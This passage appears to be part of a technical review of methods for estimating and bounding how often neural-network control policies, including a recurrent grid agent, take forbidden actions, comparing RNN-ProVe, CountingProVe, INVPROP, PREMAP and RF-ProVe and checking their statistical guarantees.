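On the 16×16 grid, where the exact baseline timed out, Marzari and Marchesini's sampling method estimated a violation rate of 0.79% in about 0.02 seconds. The estimate has an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Other methods bound the violating set from inside, by looking for regions that contain only violations, or from outside, by looking for regions that contain all of them. Researchers developed these methods for feed-forward networks, and applying them to hidden states would take some extra work.

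### Sampling hidden states

Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, draws hidden states uniformly from the box H. It keeps those that a classifier trained on recorded hidden states accepts for the cell of interest, and reports the share of accepted states that lead to a violation.

Hoeffding's inequality determines how many accepted states this takes. Let p be the violation rate among all the states the classifier would accept, and p̂ the rate in a random sample of N of them. The probability that p̂ is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

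N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The hidden width does not appear in this formula, so a policy of width 12 needs no more accepted states than one of width 4. Halving the error tolerance ε quadruples N, but reducing the failure probability δ from 1% to 0.1% raises N by only 43%.

In the paper's example, the total tolerance is 5 percentage points and the confidence is 99.9%. Marzari and Marchesini allow 1 point for the classifier's measured error rate, 2 for the uncertainty in that error rate, and 2 for the sampling of hidden states. They divide the failure probability equally between the last two, so δ is 0.0005 for each. The required number of accepted states is ln(4000)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 10,368. (The paper's formula has ln(2000), which would give 9,501, but its printed answer of 10,362 is close to the correct value.) The classifier needs the same number of test examples. If it accepts 12.7% of the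 box, collecting 10,368 accepted states takes about 82,000 draws.

The table shows the results for a million draws. The last two rows are for the task in which two agents push a box together. For this task, the method reports the rate of the worse agent.

| Task | Hidden width | Accepted states | Violation rate | Reported tolerance (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 127,359 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 0.027 s |
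| 8×8 grid | 8 | 110,293 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 0.021 s |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | 127,015 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 0.022 s |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | 41,061 | 1.18% | 1.76 | 0.018 s |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | 65,027 | 1.73% | 2.12 | 0.048 s |

These times almost certainly exclude training the classifier, which took 1,000 passes through the data. With 100,000 training examples, that would be 100 million evaluations, a hundred times as many as in the sampling run, not counting the gradient calculations. The omission does not distort the comparison with the exact baseline, which used the same classifier, but it does matter in a comparison with listing all the histories, which needs no classifier.

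The box-pushing results also contain an unexplained irregularity. On the grids, ten times as many draws produced about ten times as many accepted states, as expected. On the smaller box-pushing task, going from 100,000 draws to a million only doubled the number of accepted states, from 20,320 to 41,061. The acceptance rate therefore fell from 20% to 4%, which cannot happen if the classifier and the sampling stay the same. The larger task shows the same pattern.

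### Problems with the guarantee

Marzari and Marchesini state their guarantee at 99% confidence. For the 16×16 grid and both box-pushing tasks, the tolerance is larger than the estimate, so the guarantee does not rule out a violation rate of zero. The ranges for the 4×4 and 16×16 policies, 0.42% to 2.42% and 0% to 3.40%, overlap, so the guarantee does not show which policy has the lower violation rate. For box pushing, the confidence is lower than stated because the theorem covers only one agent. If each agent's range has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are right is at least 98%.

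The theorem itself is flawed because it multiplies a share of the accepted states by the volume of the whole box. Even a perfect classifier and unlimited samples would not correct this. A valid estimate divides the number of accepted violations by the total number of draws, which gives about 0.18% of the box for the 4×4 grid instead of 1.42%.

One could instead keep the rate as a share of feasible states and adjust the tolerance, but classifier errors then matter more. If the classifier misjudges a fraction e of the box and accepts a fraction a, the rate among accepted states can differ from the rate among feasible states by up to e/a. On the 16×16 grid, an error rate of 1.64% and an acceptance rate of 12.7% allow a difference of up to 12.9 percentage points. Including the uncertainty in the error rate and the sampling error makes the tolerance about 17 points instead of 2.61. The tolerance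 becomes 4.5 points for the 4×4 grid and 5.3 points for the 8×8 grid.

Even these tolerances are too optimistic, because they assume that the classifier was tested on uniform draws from the box. As explained earlier, the test examples were probably mostly real hidden states. Hoeffding's inequality would then bound the classifier's error on similar hidden states, but the method applies the classifier to uniform draws. If the feasible set has zero volume, every accepted draw is an error, so the 4×4 classifier would be wrong on 12.7% of the box rather than 0.03%, and e/a would be 1, which leaves no guarantee.

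The paper does not give the number of recorded examples, so the size of the test set is unknown. The reported tolerances match the classifier's error rate plus two equal terms of √(ln(400)/(2N)), where N is the number of accepted states. One of these terms represents the uncertainty in the classifier's error rate, so it should depend on the number of test examples instead. On the 4×4 grid, the tolerance fell from 3.11 to 1.00 points when the number of draws rose tenfold, but drawing more hidden states does not make the classifier's accuracy more certain. The 1.00-point tolerance is valid only if the test set had at least 127,359 examples, which would require about 637,000 recorded examples because the test set was 20% of the data.

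The acceptance rates suggest that the classifier does not closely follow the feasible states. If these states occupied the same fraction of each entry's range at every width, an acceptance rate of 12.7% at width 4 would correspond to about 60% of each range, and the rate at width 12 would be 0.6¹², or about 0.2%. The actual rate at width 12 is also 12.7%. Larger grids produce more varied histories, which could fill more of the box, but the nearly constant rate more likely reflects how the classifier extrapolates from its training data.

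Running the agent along random routes would avoid the classifier, so the tolerance would not need to allow for classifier error. By Hoeffding's inequality, 26,492 routes that end in the cell of interest give a tolerance of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence. However, random routes may rarely reach some cells.

### Rare violations

Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations require many samples, because the number grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error in the estimated rate. If the true rate is 0.01% and we want to estimate it to within a tenth of its value, ε is 0.001 percentage points, and Hoeffding's inequality requires about 26 billion accepted states at 99% confidence. Drawing them at the speed reported for the 16×16 grid would take over an hour.

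So much sampling is needed mainly because the inequality has to hold for every possible rate, including 50%, where random variation is greatest. A confidence interval that accounts for the low rate needs only about 7 million accepted states, or about a second of sampling. Such an interval would also be narrower for the existing results. On the 16×16 grid, the estimate of 0.79% is based on about 1,000 violations, and the 99% interval from random sampling alone is roughly 0.73% to 0.85%. That is about 0.06 percentage points either side, compared with 0.49 points for the sampling term in the reported tolerance. The classifier is therefore a much larger source of uncertainty than the number of samples.

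### Bounds from random cuts

CountingProVe, the approximate method of Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, cuts the input box in two, keeps either part with probability 1/2, and repeats this until an exact counter can process what remains. Each violating point remains after s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the remaining violating volume by 2ˢ gives an estimate that is correct on average, wherever the cuts are made.

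On the unit square, the violations form a triangle with an area of 0.125. A cut at h₁ = 0.75 splits the triangle into an area of 0.03125 on the left and 0.09375 on the right. Doubling the left area gives an estimate of 6.25%, and doubling the right gives 18.75%. The average of the two estimates is 12.5%, which is the triangle's exact share of the square.

A single estimate can be too high, so the method multiplies it by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds k times its average with probability at most 1/k, so the reduced estimate exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The method computes t reduced estimates and keeps the smallest, which is too high only if all t are. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this happens with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to safe points gives a lower bound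 on the safe share, and therefore an upper bound on the violation rate. Both bounds hold together with probability at least 98.4%, slightly below the 99% in the paper, which does not add the two failure probabilities.

Poor cuts loosen the bounds but do not invalidate them. In the example, the smallest of 350 results would almost certainly be 6.2%, half the true rate. A cut that divided the violations equally would give 12.3% every time. CountingProVe therefore samples violating points and cuts at their median.

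| Network | Inputs | Exact rate | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2_20 | 2 | 20.78% | 19.7% to 22.6% | 42 min |
| Model 5_09 | 5 | Timeout | 8.42% to 13.2% | 122 min |
| Model 10_76 | 10 | Timeout | 74.25% to 77.23% | 300 min |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | 5 | Timeout | 2.35% to 5.22% | 240 min |

The timeouts are for the original exact counter, which had a 24-hour limit. CountingProVe is faster, but plain sampling gives a similar interval with far less computation. An interval 3 percentage points wide at 99% confidence takes 11,774 uniform samples, whereas CountingProVe uses up to 3 million random points to choose where to cut. Both guarantees are statistical, so the extra computation does not make the result more certain.

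Even with perfect cuts, β = 0.02 makes the interval at least 1.4 percentage points wide, because each bound loses 1.4% of the share it measures and the two shares add up to 100%. This is too coarse for a rate below 1%. On a property that all the ACAS Xu networks satisfy, the intervals for the five networks reported had a lower bound of 0% and upper bounds between 2.26% and 2.88%. Reducing the minimum width to 0.1 points would take about 4,600 repetitions instead of 350.

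### Enclosing all the violations

A preimage is the set of all inputs that produce a given kind of output. If every hidden state were feasible, the violating set Γ would be the preimage of the margins at or below zero. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) compute a region guaranteed to contain the whole preimage. The region's volume is an upper bound on the volume of the violating set, and if the region is empty, there are no violations.

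Their method, INVPROP, uses linear bounds in an unusual way. A standard verifier knows only the range of the inputs when it bounds the hidden units. INVPROP also uses the condition on the output, which lets it ignore inputs that cannot be violations. The unit square shows the effect. The network has one unit, r = ReLU(z) with z = h₁ + h₂ − 1, and the margin is 0.5 − r. Over the whole square, z ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper line for r gives

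0.5 − r ≥ −z/2

A violation has a margin of at most 0, so z must be at least 0. The neuron is therefore stable among violations, so r equals z and the margin is exactly 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. Since h₂ is at most 1, h₁ must be at least 0.5, and by symmetry so must h₂. Two rounds have reduced the region from the whole square to its top right quarter, which has an area of 0.25. Bounding h₁ + h₂ as well gives h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5, which leaves exactly the triangle.

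In a larger network, the method uses a Lagrange multiplier to include the condition on the output, and gradient ascent to adjust the multiplier and the slopes of the lines. It tightens the bounds of every layer repeatedly, because with the output condition included, a better bound on a late layer can also improve the bound on an earlier one. It then bounds the violating inputs in any chosen direction. Each direction adds one flat boundary, and the result is a convex region.

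Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a controller for a moving object whose state variables are position and velocity, looking for the states from which the object would enter an obstacle ten steps later. In 18 seconds, INVPROP enclosed these states in a region 1.46 times their estimated true volume. The best previous method took 43 seconds and produced a region about 4,000 times that volume. On a drone model with six state variables, INVPROP bounded the three position variables in 214 seconds. The paper describes the resulting box as 257 times smaller than the previous method's, but the volumes it lists, 0.0000249 and 0.064, differ by a factor of about 2,600.

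A single convex region can poorly describe violations that occur in several places. If small groups of violations lie in two opposite corners of a box, the smallest box containing both groups is the original box. Splitting the inputs solves this problem in low dimensions, but Kotha and colleagues warn that their splitting might not scale to higher ones. They also used INVPROP on an object-detection network with 8,112 inputs and 167,000 neurons, but only to help prove robustness, and they did not measure a preimage.

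### Regions made up only of violations

Showing that a policy fails at least a certain share of the time requires a region inside the violating set. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes both a region inside this set and one that contains it. As in the neuron-splitting method of Wang and Tsiotras, the linear upper bound on the margin identifies states that must be violations, and the lower bound identifies states that must be safe.

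PREMAP chooses its lines to cover as much volume as possible, whereas most verifiers choose theirs to get the best bound at the worst input, which is what a robustness proof needs. On the unit square, the lower line for r can have any slope from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1, the region of proven violations is the whole triangle, or 12.5% of the square. With a slope of 0.8 the region covers 7%, and with a slope of 0.5 it shrinks to a single corner point. PREMAP draws random points and uses gradient descent to find slopes that cover as many of them as possible. It then splits the part of the domain with the largest estimated gap between the true preimage and the covered region. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid region.

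*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster successor to PREMAP. It chooses neurons whose linear bounds are especially loose, draws new samples when a part contains too few, and uses each split to tighten the bounds of earlier layers too. The paper compares the two versions on networks that control simulated vehicles and other systems, splitting only on ReLU neurons, with a ten-minute limit. For balancing a pole on a cart, which has four inputs, PREMAP covered 27% of the preimage before time ran out, while PREMAP2 covered 78% in 21 seconds. For an aircraft-formation task with eight inputs, PREMAP covered nothing and PREMAP2 covered 47%.

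PREMAP2 can also handle many more inputs. Björklund and colleagues let the colours vary freely in a rectangle of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels in a traffic-sign image, which gives 27 to 108 inputs. In 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one, PREMAP2 covered at least 90% of the colourings that keep the correct label. PREMAP reached that coverage in 50% and 36% of cases, and the box-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues in 29% and 13%.

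A hidden width of 12 is therefore not too large in itself, but these image tasks are easier than the grid agent in that most colourings do not change the label. As a result, the preimage fills nearly the whole box, and the method may leave up to a tenth of it uncovered. That gap would be far too large for estimating a violation rate of 0.79%. The method would have to cover the small violating set directly, and covering 90% of it would give a lower bound of about 0.71%.

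The regions are certain, but their volumes are usually estimates. PREMAP and PREMAP2 estimate volumes by sampling, because computing the exact volume of a polytope is slow. Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP2 with the method of Boetius and colleagues on a small example about predicting high incomes. The method of Boetius and colleagues guarantees that the network predicts a high income for between 67.8% and 68.8% of men, while PREMAP2 gave an average of 69.5% for both its lower and its upper bound. PREMAP2 had split every neuron, so its region was exact and the discrepancy came from estimating the region's volume. PREMAP2 can report confidence intervals for such estimates by resampling the points it has already drawn.

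The income example also uses a non-uniform distribution, which PREMAP2 represents by giving each sample a weight. This could help with hidden states, since some occur far more often than others. But if a few samples carry most of the weight, the estimate is no better than if only those samples had been used. Björklund and colleagues advise caution when the effective number of samples is below about 1% of the total. Weighting by a classifier that accepts 12.7% of the box would stay above that threshold. The actual hidden states occupy no volume in the box, so weighting by them would fall below it.

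### Boxes learned from samples

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) approximates the preimage with decision trees instead of linear bounds. Its method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 random inputs, labels each by whether it belongs to the preimage, and trains many small decision trees on the labels. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those in which every labelled point belongs to the preimage. A box may pass this test only because it contains few points, so RF-ProVe draws n new points from it and discards it if any of them falls outside the preimage.

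The number n follows from a short calculation. If less than a fraction R of the box belongs to the preimage, the probability that all n points do is less than Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ = δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R

With δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150,000 samples for the same tolerance and confidence. The test needs fewer because it accepts a box only if no sampled point fails.

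The following results come from tests with the original PREMAP. "Coverage" is the estimated share of the preimage that the regions contain. Two of the tasks use wider input ranges than in the PREMAP2 tests, so the results are not directly comparable.

| Task | Inputs | PREMAP: regions, coverage, time | RF-ProVe: regions, coverage, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 4 | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
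| Lunar landing | 8 | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | 8 | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

About 0.3% of the points in RF-ProVe's regions were outside the preimage, while PREMAP's regions contain no such points. On synthetic data with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe's coverage stayed above 75% and its error below 5%.

The guarantee allows each box to fail with probability 0.1%, so the chance that at least one of 136 boxes fails could be as high as 13.6%. Requiring a total failure probability of 0.1% across 1,024 candidate boxes would only double n, to 2,761. The method also accepts a box without new points if it already contains n training points. Those points are not independent evidence, because they were used to build the tree that defines the box.

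The coverage theorem does not apply to the experiments because it requires far more training points than the 20,000 RF-ProVe uses. It needs about n points in every cube with sides of length 2⁻ᴰ, where D is the depth of the trees. At the paper's depth of 5, this takes over 1.4 million points for two inputs and about 10²¹ for twelve. The coverage figures are therefore sampled estimates, which is a reasonable way to obtain them but does not guarantee coverage in advance.

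### Applying these bounds to hidden states

All four methods start from a box of inputs, so they would need a way to exclude infeasible hidden states. The learned classifier could do this if one treats it and the policy as a single network with several outputs. A state then counts as a violation if the classifier accepts it and the forbidden action's Q-value is at least as high as those of the three other actions. These conditions are four linear inequalities on the outputs, the form that PREMAP and INVPROP accept. Any proof would concern the states that the classifier accepts, so the classifier's errors would carry over to it.

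CountingProVe would also need an exact counter for the small boxes that remain after its cuts. Because the GRU's violating region is curved, this counter would have to work on a grid of points or stop at a minimum box size. The rate among accepted states is a ratio, so the method would have to bound the accepted volume as well.

The GRU is the main obstacle to using INVPROP and PREMAP. Both were developed for ReLU networks, and the GRU's gates would require bounding planes like those of Ko and colleagues. INVPROP is already part of α,β-CROWN, which can bound the GRU's products, but nobody has reported using the two together on a recurrent policy. For a hidden state of width 12, enclosing the violations in a box takes 24 bounds, two for each entry, which should be manageable. PREMAP could split the ReLU neurons in the later layers, but the gates would remain nonlinear, so it would also have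 to split the hidden state. Halving each of the 12 dimensions just once produces 4,096 boxes.

RF-ProVe would be the easiest to adapt because it only needs to run the policy and the classifier, whatever functions they contain. The difficulty would be finding enough violations to learn from. On the 16×16 grid, accepted violations make up about 0.1% of the box, so 20,000 random states would include only about 20, compared with about 295 on the 8×8 grid. Drawing 300,000 states on the larger grid would give a similar number to the 8×8 grid, and would take less than a hundredth of a second at the speeds reported for RNN-ProVe. The resulting boxes would show which hidden states lead to a collision, and a monitor could check for these while the agent runs.
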